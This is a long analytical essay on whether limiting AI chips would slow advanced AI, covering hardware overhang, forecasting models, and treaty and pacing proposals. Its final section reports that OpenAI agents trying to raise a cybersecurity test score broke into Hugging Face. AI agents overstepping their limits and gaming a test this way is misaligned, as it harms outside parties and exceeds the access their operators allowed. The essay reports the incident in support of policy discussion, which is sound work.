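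They got 2.58 when they measured compute as raw calculation, and about 0 when they measured it as the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its best models. They had only 27 data points and no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise describes the evidence as mixed, and says it is unclear whether experiments have to grow as the biggest models do.

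The worst case for a chip limit is that labour can replace compute, because AI researchers could then make methods improve much faster on the chips that already exist. The sudden jump would come during the freeze, so ending the limit gradually would not prevent it. If labour can't replace compute, a freeze would stop extra AI researchers from speeding up the work. The work could still continue, because the biggest models would no longer be growing and companies could run as many full-size experiments as before. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in compute drives progress in methods, so in their model slower compute growth also slows that progress.

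### The search for precedents

If pauses usually lead to sudden jumps, the histories of other technologies should contain examples. For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched a database of 135 cost and production records and 21 case studies of technological progress, several hundred graphs in all. He looked for a clear trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend. The pause had to have a cause outside the technology, such as a war or a law. The recovery had to come from better inputs, meaning things the technology depends on, as AI depends on chips.

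He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947, and there was little progress until 1963, when someone first broke the record with a jet-powered car. Engineers had developed jet engines, the crucial input, for aircraft while record-breaking was stalled. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite get back to the old trend, and progress stalled again. Very few people try to break the land speed record, so this is weak evidence about an industry as large as AI.

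Progress in fibre-optic cables fits the graph better, because it paused and then fully recovered. But the pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cable needed three changes to work at once. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. Neither case shows what happens when a government stops progress and then allows it again.

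Heninger also looked for bans that governments had completely reversed. One was Prohibition in the United States, which lasted from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved and other countries kept making alcohol. He could not find comparable production costs from before and after, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

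Readers proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a counterexample. It limited the building of battleships, but aircraft kept improving, and the United States later built a huge fleet of aircraft carriers. By one set of figures, US Navy tonnage grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. Heninger found that the US Navy, and maybe the Italian one, seemed to fit the pattern, while the other great powers' navies did not. He also concluded that the data were too unreliable to use. The treaty had ended in 1936, and the great expansion came with the war. The example shows how fast a frightened country can build, which is relevant to AI, but it doesn't show that the treaty stored up the growth.

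Heninger suggested several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for instance, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced it the following year. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may not return. And the input may stop improving if it loses its main customer.

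That last reason is weaker for AI now than it was in 2023. A ban on training would still let companies run their existing models, which takes enormous numbers of chips. A reader commenting on the survey's AI Impacts page made the related objection that most technologies are held back by a lack of research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Heninger's survey is a good reason not to treat a leap as the normal result of a pause, but it can't rule one out for a technology that depends so heavily on a single input.

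### Whether a pause would backfire

Overhang is one of several reasons opponents give for thinking that pausing AI would make it more dangerous. They also argue that safety researchers would have to test their ideas on outdated models, and they expect research to move underground or to countries with looser rules. As those countries caught up, governments would face pressure to end the pause abruptly, which would make a sudden jump more likely.

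Most proposals for a pause leave out hardware, and the overhang part of this case rests on that omission. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, chips will provide 16 times as much computation per dollar after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty, and developers could use all of that improvement as soon as the pause ended. Better chips would also make existing models more capable during the pause, because a model can solve harder problems when it has more compute to work through them.

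The obvious reply is to slow hardware too, which would remove the spare chips but would not bring in countries outside the agreement or give safety researchers newer models. Opponents of a pause expect hardware limits to be much harder politically. That is a serious practical objection, but in making it they concede that a working limit on chips would reduce the overhang.

Even with no limit on hardware, AI development probably wouldn't fully catch up after a pause to where it would otherwise have been. A pause reduces demand for chips, data centers and researchers, and some of the lost work has to be done in sequence. Developers would also need time to turn spare compute into better models. If that took as long as the same progress would have taken without a pause, safety researchers would have just as much time with the intermediate models.

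In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman lists the main points of disagreement. He writes that rapid progress would follow a limit on training only if the limit ended suddenly or people evaded it, and if developers could catch up to where they would have been without it. He expected them to catch up only partly, because a pause interrupts the process that drives progress, in which developers learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one, and AI products bring in money and talent.

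Stein-Perlman also noted that overhang does not apply to policies that make compute more expensive. This is true while the higher price lasts. If a government repealed a heavy tax on chips all at once, developers could afford much more compute, although manufacturers would still have to make the extra chips.

Some people have gone further and argued that AI developers should race ahead to use up the available hardware, so that the smartest AI always needs most of the world's computers and nobody can suddenly run thousands of copies of it. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, If Anyone Builds It, 2025) calls this "a pretty bad argument". An AI that used a large share of the world's computers might be clever enough to find much more efficient algorithms, which could soon make it possible to run thousands of faster AIs. Training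 also takes far more hardware than running one copy of the finished model, so the end of a training run frees up chips for many copies.

They add that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. This is a good reason to doubt his sincerity, but it doesn't show the argument is wrong. Their point about training is stronger, because it applies no matter how smoothly AI progresses. Some overhang exists after every large training run, and the bigger the run, the more copies the developer can start at once.

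*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* connects this to the choice between slowing hardware and slowing software. It assumes that AI progress becomes explosive at a fixed level of capability, which developers can reach through spending, hardware or software. If they reach that level mostly through hardware, many easy software improvements remain, and a large population of AI researchers can find them very quickly. In the model, pausing software research therefore makes the eventual explosion faster.

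By the same logic, slowing hardware would make the jump gentler, because developers would already have used up more of the easy software improvements. This is a point in favour of chip limits, but the model can't show how much it matters. Its author chose several of the numbers arbitrarily and warned that the model might be wrong in important ways.

### How a chip limit ends

A permanent limit is never lifted, so it doesn't release a backlog. The main danger is that better methods gradually make it useless. To keep the same protection, governments would have to tighten the limit every year or restrict AI research as well. Someone who broke the limit using the latest methods could also advance very suddenly, since everyone else would be relying on it.

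Ending a slowdown gradually is much safer. Suppose chip designers kept working through a five-year production freeze and had a 5.4-fold improvement in price-performance ready to build. If governments let chips return to the old trend over the next five years, price-performance would have to grow about 1.96-fold a year. That is close to the 1.91-fold growth of 2025, a very good year, but sustained for five years. Growth would be fast, but far more gradual than a sudden 5.4-fold jump. Governments could slow it further by letting chips improve at the normal rate without ever catching up to the old trend.

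The effect of abruptly ending a limit depends on what it covered. If governments had stopped chip research, companies would have few finished designs to release, and progress would resume from roughly where it stopped. If governments had capped production, companies would need to build fabs and machines before they could make many more chips. Limits on owning or using chips are the most dangerous to lift suddenly, because the chips already exist. A developer that had spent years improving its methods on scarce hardware could switch on a warehouse full of chips within days.

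Overhang is therefore a strong objection to a temporary ban on large training runs that leaves chip production alone, but a weak objection to a lasting slowdown in chip research. As an objection to a cap on chip production, its strength is between the two, and the risk of a sudden jump is low if governments raise the cap slowly. The serious remaining danger is that AI researchers suddenly find much better methods that run on existing chips. A limit on new chips can't prevent that, and there is too little evidence to tell whether it could happen.

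## How much a hardware slowdown would delay advanced AI

A hardware slowdown would delay advanced AI by less than it delays computing, because companies would still raise their budgets and researchers would still find better methods. How much less is disputed, and depends on whether researchers need ever more compute to find those methods. If they do, the slowdown would also delay better methods. If not, methods would keep improving at the same pace, and AI systems that do research may improve them fast enough to offset the slower hardware.

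### A model in which compute drives progress

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months. Compute also grew steadily in those years. Whitfill and colleagues modeled how the two are connected to predict how slower compute growth would affect time horizons.

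The model starts from this equation:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is the compute used for training, and *A* measures how efficient the methods are. *A* × *C* is effective compute, so the equation means only that time horizon depends on effective compute. Another equation describes how methods improve:

rate of change of *A* ∝ *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × *E*<sup>λ</sup>

*E* is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. The equation has no term for researchers because the model assumes that companies have plenty of labour, human or artificial, but lack compute to test ideas.

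Suppose compute grows by the same percentage every year. Methods then settle into steady improvement too, at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If companies also keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, this follows:

growth in *Y* = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

Here ε is the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. Growth rates are logarithmic, so halving compute growth means slowing it from fourfold a year to twofold. In the model, this also halves the growth rate of time horizon. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so the ratio of the two growth rates is close to one.

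The argument only works if ε is constant. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, since each developer had used the same methods across its family. Ten times as much training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long, and this ratio held fairly well over a ten-thousandfold range of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for the largest Llama models, which had too little training data for their size.

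This support is modest because it comes from two families and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The test also does not cover the equation for methods, which accounts for roughly half of any slowdown the model predicts.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI completes one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after growth has slowed. The delays would be longer if extra compute brings diminishing returns, and there were hints of this in the results for the largest models tested. One-week tasks would then be delayed by seven years instead of two.

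The forecast assumes that price-performance keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so a hardware slowdown would add to this delay.

The model's weakest point is its treatment of labour. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown about 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slowed the growth of time horizons by 45% instead of 50%. This result depends on companies hiring slowly. If AI systems made the effective research workforce grow tenfold a year while compute grew fourfold, the same formula implies that halving compute growth would slow progress by only about 28%. The model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own methods faster and faster without extra hardware.

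### The slowdown already on its way

Compute would probably grow more slowly even if no government intervened. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to its lead time, the time between planning a project and using the result. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes around half a year. Building a new data center takes one to two years, and building a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five.

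Investors are unlikely to invest a trillion dollars before they know whether a hundred billion paid off, and longer lead times make them wait longer to find out. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date to around 2035.

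The size of the effect is uncertain. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and Epoch AI thought the true increase in lead time might be half its estimate. But growth in AI chip sales has slowed since 2023, which is consistent with this reasoning.

A policy's effect is only the delay it adds to this baseline. A government cap that let compute grow no more than twofold a year might have changed very little by 2030. But a freeze on chip improvement would have a larger effect as growth in budgets slows.

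### If only the chips stopped improving

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year, with better chips supplying a factor of 1.4 and bigger budgets supplying the rest. If chips stop improving, compute grows 2.9-fold a year. That growth is 24% slower on a logarithmic scale, so in the model a seven-month doubling time becomes about nine months, and any given milestone takes about a third longer to reach.

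That assumes methods slow down along with compute. If methods instead kept improving 3.5-fold a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimated, ending chip improvement would slow progress by only 13%, lengthening the doubling time from seven months to eight. The table applies both assumptions to an AI system that would otherwise be four years away.

| Growth in compute before the freeze | Time to reach the system if methods depend entirely on compute | Time if methods improve 3.5-fold a year regardless |
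|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 5.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 2.5× a year | 6.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 2× a year | 7.8 years | 4.8 years |

Estimates of the delay range from seven months to nearly four years, mostly because of the disagreement about methods. The delay is also longer for systems that are further in the future. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, a hardware freeze would delay a system ten years away by two to six years, and a system one year away by two to seven months.

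Even those small delays are overestimates for AI systems that are close to being built, because they are measured from when chips stop improving, which happens some time after a government acts. Leading chips take so long to design and produce that a ban on chip research starting in early 2027 would not affect the chips of 2027, and probably not most of those of 2028.

Some critics think the benchmarks make advanced AI look closer than it is. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or about three years at seven months per doubling. If AI's performance on real work lags the benchmarks by that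 much, slower chip progress would have more time to delay advanced AI. A freeze would add about 11 months to those five doublings alone.

### Limiting the number of chips

A cap on chip output would delay AI more than a freeze on chip quality. The next table compares the two over five years, assuming that the computing power of chips sold would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, that better chips account for a factor of 1.4 of this growth, and that nobody retires old chips. The last column shows how long unrestricted growth would take to produce the same chip stock.

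| Policy | Computing power of the chip stock after five years | Equivalent time without limits |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 98× | 5 years |
| Chips stop improving, output keeps growing | 28× | 3.6 years |
| Number made each year stays fixed, chips keep improving | 13× | 2.8 years |
| Number made stays fixed and chips stop improving | 5.6× | 1.9 years |
| No new chips | 1× | 0 years |

If AI progress follows compute, freezing chip quality for five years would delay it by about 1.4 years. Capping the number of chips at its current level would delay it by 2.2 years, even though the chips would keep getting better. The cap takes effect faster because recently sold chips make up so much of the stock. Doing both would delay progress by slightly over three years.

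Even the strictest of these caps lets the stock nearly double in the first year, since a year's output at the current rate is almost as large as everything already installed. Only a ban on new AI chips would stop compute from growing quickly. Companies could reduce the effect of any of these policies for a while by moving chips from serving customers to research.

### Stopping all growth in compute

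*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, describes a more detailed model that includes labour as well as compute. It estimates when companies will have an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading project's entire programming staff. The model starts from METR's time horizon trend, then allows for slower growth in compute and hiring, AI speeding up AI research, and the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

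After that point, progress depends mainly on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Extra programming helps less and less, because the project runs short of compute to test what its programmers write.

In early 2026, one of the model's developers used it to see what would happen if compute for both training and experiments stopped growing. The run used parameters chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project.

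| When compute stops growing | Automated Coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

Stopping hardware progress in 2027 would delay the Automated Coder by about nine years. If a government waited until 2029 to act, the delay would shrink to about one year.

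The developer explained the nine-year delay with rough arithmetic. Ten times as much compute for experiments yields about 2.5 times as much research effort, and growth in compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in that effort. If compute for experiments stopped growing, improvement in methods would gradually fall towards 30% of its normal pace, averaging about half over the first dozen years. Training compute would also stop growing, which would halve the pace of progress again. AI would then advance at about a quarter of its usual speed, so three years of progress would take about twelve.

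The date of a halt matters because a halt stops growth but doesn't remove existing chips. By 2029, companies would have two more years' worth of hardware, and an Automated Coder would be little more than a year away. Progress in methods slows only gradually after a halt, so a late halt has little time to affect it. In the model, compute and hiring would also be growing more slowly by then, so a halt would prevent less growth.

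A late halt is more effective at lengthening the final stage, from Automated Coder to superintelligence. Even if compute stops growing in 2029, that stage takes about three times as long as it otherwise would. Safety researchers may value those extra years more than earlier ones, because they could study systems much closer to the dangerous ones.

These dates are out of date because AI Futures moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a spring 2026 update. A halt at the start of 2029 would now probably come after that milestone. If the rest of the model carried over unchanged, a halt in spring 2027 would come as long before the milestone as the 2029 halt did in the original run, and would cause a delay of about a year.

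The model's developers say many of its parameters are intuitive guesses. One developer, Eli, gave an 80% range of 2027 to 2085 for the Automated Coder. A simpler model by Thomas Kwa, which METR published in February 2026, has only eight parameters and predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development around 2032. The exact delays from these runs are unreliable. The more reliable finding is that limits on compute are far more useful if governments impose them years before AI can do most AI research. If that point is only a year or two away, slower chips will arrive too late to affect it.

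The AI Futures model and the time horizon model give different predictions for a complete halt in compute growth, but both predict a long slowdown in AI progress rather than a stop. In the time horizon model, growth in time horizons falls to zero only as a long-run limit. Under that model's equation for methods, researchers with a fixed supply of compute keep finding improvements, at an ever slower rate.

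### Measuring progress in methods

The faster methods improve, the less any limit on hardware matters. Estimates of how fast they improve vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 2 to 22 months, and that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better methods had. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5-fold a year has a 95% confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, put the rate at about sixfold a year.

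Methods seem to have accounted for a larger share of AI progress since 2024. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, can see data that outsiders have to estimate. He added that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each.

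That is a small amount of hardware by current standards. Running at 30% of their top speed, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do the whole calculation in under six weeks, and that many chips is a tiny fraction of the world's supply. A limit on new chips would not stop anyone with a large data center from repeating such a run. It would slow AI mainly by restricting experiments and the number of AI systems companies can run. Even so, Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

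Some of the progress credited to better methods comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the public recipes and public text collections of different years. They found that from 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Chip limits would do little to stop people from collecting and filtering text, although using AI to write or grade training data takes compute.

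Together, those gains multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, much slower than the other estimates. Patel and Han studied only public techniques and the initial stage of training. Their models were also tiny, and many improvements help more at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. If so, part of the progress at the frontier depends on companies continuing to build bigger systems and would fade if compute stopped growing.

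Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, thinks this effect is too small to matter much. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), he imagines a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and 4 times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. Someone who compared the two ends of that range would credit the technique with a large gain that came mostly from scale. But AI companies probably measure progress every few months. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the technique's advantage rises by only about 4% in three months, so scale barely inflates the measured progress.

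Davidson's argument about growth in training runs is fairly convincing, but it doesn't show that researchers could find the same techniques with fewer experiments. He has no data from AI companies, and he asks them to publish the measurements that would test his guess.

Recent trends fit poorly with a model driven by compute alone. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated figures, put the doubling time of recent models' time horizons at about 3.5 months, half the earlier figure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Growth in chip sales was slowing at the time, so growth in time horizon should have slowed too if it were always a fixed multiple of growth in compute. Worldwide sales are only a rough guide to what leading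 companies spend on research, but the speed-up is hard to explain without a large improvement in methods.

### AI that does the research

If AI systems can do AI research, methods may improve quickly even if hardware progress slows. The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

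A doubling like that makes slowing chip progress much less effective at delaying AI. The system in the earlier example was four years away when compute grew fourfold a year and methods improved 3.5-fold. If AI researchers double the overall pace by improving methods, the system is two years away, and ending chip improvement would delay it by less than two months instead of seven. This assumes that the improved methods don't need more compute.

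METR's evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), also offers a rival explanation for why Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and AI agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic's speedup was similar in size, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit later, from training models to reason by reinforcement learning (rewarding them for solving problems). That would be a single improvement in method rather than a self-reinforcing speedup.

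This explains the public data well, but METR saw the private data and still thought AI was the main cause. The evidence that the doubling happened is stronger than the evidence for what caused it. Whether or not AI was the main cause, the doubling came from better ways of making models, not from better chips.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI published its figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the initial stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

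The timing allows another explanation for this besides AI researchers. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to train larger models for two years, while its researchers kept finding better methods. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary research and a large amount of unused compute within a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around that time as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

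If gw is right, this is a small-scale example of algorithmic overhang. It is also a hint about what a hardware slowdown would do, because when OpenAI's models stopped growing, its researchers kept improving their methods and its products kept getting better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

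But OpenAI did not lack compute during those years. Its spending on compute more than doubled between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and it could use the new chips for reinforcement learning and experiments. Anthropic's spending grew even faster. All the evidence that methods can advance rapidly comes from companies whose hardware was expanding quickly, so nobody has seen AI research accelerate while compute stood still.

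AI systems that do research need chips, as do their experiments, so a company that cannot get more hardware has to choose between running more of these systems and running more experiments. Better methods ease that limit by reducing the computing power each system needs, but they don't remove it. Halting chip production would therefore probably slow AI research a good deal, even after AI took over most of the work. Halting only chip improvement would slow it much less, because companies could keep buying more chips of existing designs.

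## Proposals to limit chips, and their alternatives

Most of the detailed plans for slowing AI published in 2025 and 2026 would not restrict chip research. Some would stop factories from making more AI chips, and some would control what owners do with the chips they have. Others would only regulate how AI companies divide their computing power between research and serving customers. The plans differ a lot in how quickly they would work and how much inspectors would need to see.

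### Closing the factories

The most direct plan is a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Factories would stop producing cutting-edge chips, but people could keep using the chips they already had. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) briefly describes this plan. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely.

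The plan assumes that the world doesn't yet have enough chips for dangerous AI. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If those forecasts were right, a moratorium starting then would have prevented 99% of the compute expected in 2030.

The moratorium's biggest advantage is that rival countries could check it without trusting each other. A government can tell whether a fab has closed from satellite images and electricity use, whereas an inspector needs access to a data center to find out what its chips are being used for. Barnett and colleagues graded how ready the tools for controlling chip production are, where "high" means that no technological hurdles remain and "low" means that nobody has a working prototype.

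| What governments would have to do | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Notice when someone builds a new fab | High |
| Confirm that a fab has shut down | High |
| Control chipmaking machines and materials | Medium |
| Inspect working fabs, for example to enforce a maximum output | Medium |
| Check that new chips contain monitoring hardware that works as specified | Low |

A complete shutdown does better on these grades than a cap on output. But leading fabs also make processors for phones and laptops. If governments let a fab keep making those, satellite images would show only that it was operating, and it would take inspectors inside to tell which chips it was producing. A complete shutdown is therefore the easiest version to verify, but it also does the most damage outside AI.

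Barnett and colleagues add that one country might impose the moratorium alone as a last resort, and that this possibility could encourage rivals to cooperate. Almost any country acting alone would have to force factories in other countries to close, which could start a war.

Barnett and colleagues also suggest that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without rules on existing chips or algorithm research. That now looks too optimistic. At its recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the world's AI computing capacity has almost quadrupled since they wrote. In the AI Futures Project's model, halting compute growth in 2029 instead of 2027 eliminated most of the delay. Barnett and colleagues do say that the plan's effectiveness depends on how soon governments adopt it.

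### A treaty on training

MIRI's fuller plan, from November 2025, would let chip factories stay open and supervise the chips instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead, if both could be persuaded to sign. It would limit the number of operations a developer may use to train a model, with stricter limits for models that existed before the treaty took effect, because they have already had some training.

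| Operations used in training | New model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | Allowed | Allowed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> | Allowed with approval and monitoring | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Allowed with approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned | Banned |

These limits are very low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow. The limit would have to be up to a hundred times higher to allow most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Companies could keep running models like these but could not train replacements in the same way. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit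 too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

The treaty would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals. It would also make cheating slow, because 16 H100s running at 30% of their top speed would need almost seven years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

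Enforcing the rule would be much harder than watching fabs, because inspectors would have to find the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues want governments to combine sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity data, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They considered tracking only new chips, since these will soon greatly outnumber the old ones. They rejected this because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

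The search would have to be extremely thorough. 10,000 hidden H100s would be only about one in every 2,000 AI chips shipped by late 2025, but they could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about four days. That many chips together would need a lot of power and cooling, which would make them easier to find than this ratio suggests.

Once inspectors had found the chips, they would have to tell whether the owners were training new models or only running existing ones. At first, this would require continuing physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this monitoring, which would allow more kinds of use with fewer inspections.

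Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last decades if necessary. Governments might lift it once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and agreed on which methods work. They think a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially, but might not be enough. They admit the treaty could fail earlier because of a secret government project or a country that never joined. Leaders might then have to choose between waiting for a rival to build superintelligence and racing to build it themselves.

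### Why the treaty also limits research

The treaty bans some research because better algorithms would gradually make its limits on chips useless. If methods keep improving threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after three years 16 H100s will need about three months to train a model that would originally have taken them almost seven years. To keep the same protection, the treaty would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to less than one. Authorities would soon have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong anyway.

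Progress can also come in sudden leaps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Steady improvement would at least give governments warning that the treaty was weakening, but a leap might not. Someone could also invent a kind of AI that is completely different from today's neural networks and needs far less hardware.

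Ideas are harder to inspect than chips, but Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Under the treaty, governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Developers training medium-sized models could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had broken the ban. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

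The ban might be easier to enforce than it sounds, because most leading researchers work for a few companies. But the plan depends on stopping before AI systems can do much of the research themselves. If they can, Scher and colleagues say, governments will have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require more invasive inspections. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic suggests that a treaty signed now would probably need those controls.

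### Reserves, data centers and locks on chips

A government could also reduce the number of chips in use without closing any factories. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry and colleagues raised the idea of a government "compute reserve". The government would buy chips and hold them back when it wanted AI to progress more slowly, then release them when it was safe to speed up.

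Buying AI chips and holding them in reserve would be expensive and could defeat its own purpose. Taking half of the AI chips sold in 2025 off the market would have cost nearly $100 billion and given manufacturers a reason to build more fabs. The reserve would also be a large hardware overhang, which a future government could release all at once.

Stopping the construction of data centers would be simpler. Companies would have nowhere to put most of their new chips, although they could replace old chips with better ones in existing buildings. Fabs could keep making chips and sell them to other countries. A national ban on construction would therefore mainly limit where people use chips, and it would limit the world total only if enough countries joined.

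Anthony Aguirre proposed hard limits on computation in an essay. A later version, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), proposes building those limits into chips to help enforce them. According to Barnett and colleagues' summary, Aguirre would also make companies more legally liable for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence.

They give this kind of hardware enforcement a low readiness grade. It also conflicts with a production moratorium. Most chips in use today were not designed to enforce a treaty. Unless engineers can add reliable locks to them, manufacturers will have to make replacements, so closing the fabs too early would leave the world with the chips that are hardest to supervise.

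### Rationing computing power inside AI companies

Interest in less drastic measures grew in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the break-in forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "pacing" AI development, or controlling how soon more capable systems arrive.

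The AI Futures Project responded with a plan that would not limit chip production. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that each company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, so a company that used this compute to improve its models would be giving its discoveries to competitors. An auditor would therefore not need to judge whether a project was about safety.

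They also consider a temporary ban on any improvement to models, and a rule that companies may only use models at least nine months old to help with AI research. Their ideal is a limit on risk itself, which independent assessors would enforce. This would reward companies for choosing safer methods, but the assessors would need to measure a risk that experts disagree about enormously. The example limit they give, 1% existential risk a month, would also be alarmingly loose if it stayed in force, because it would add up to more than 11% in a year.

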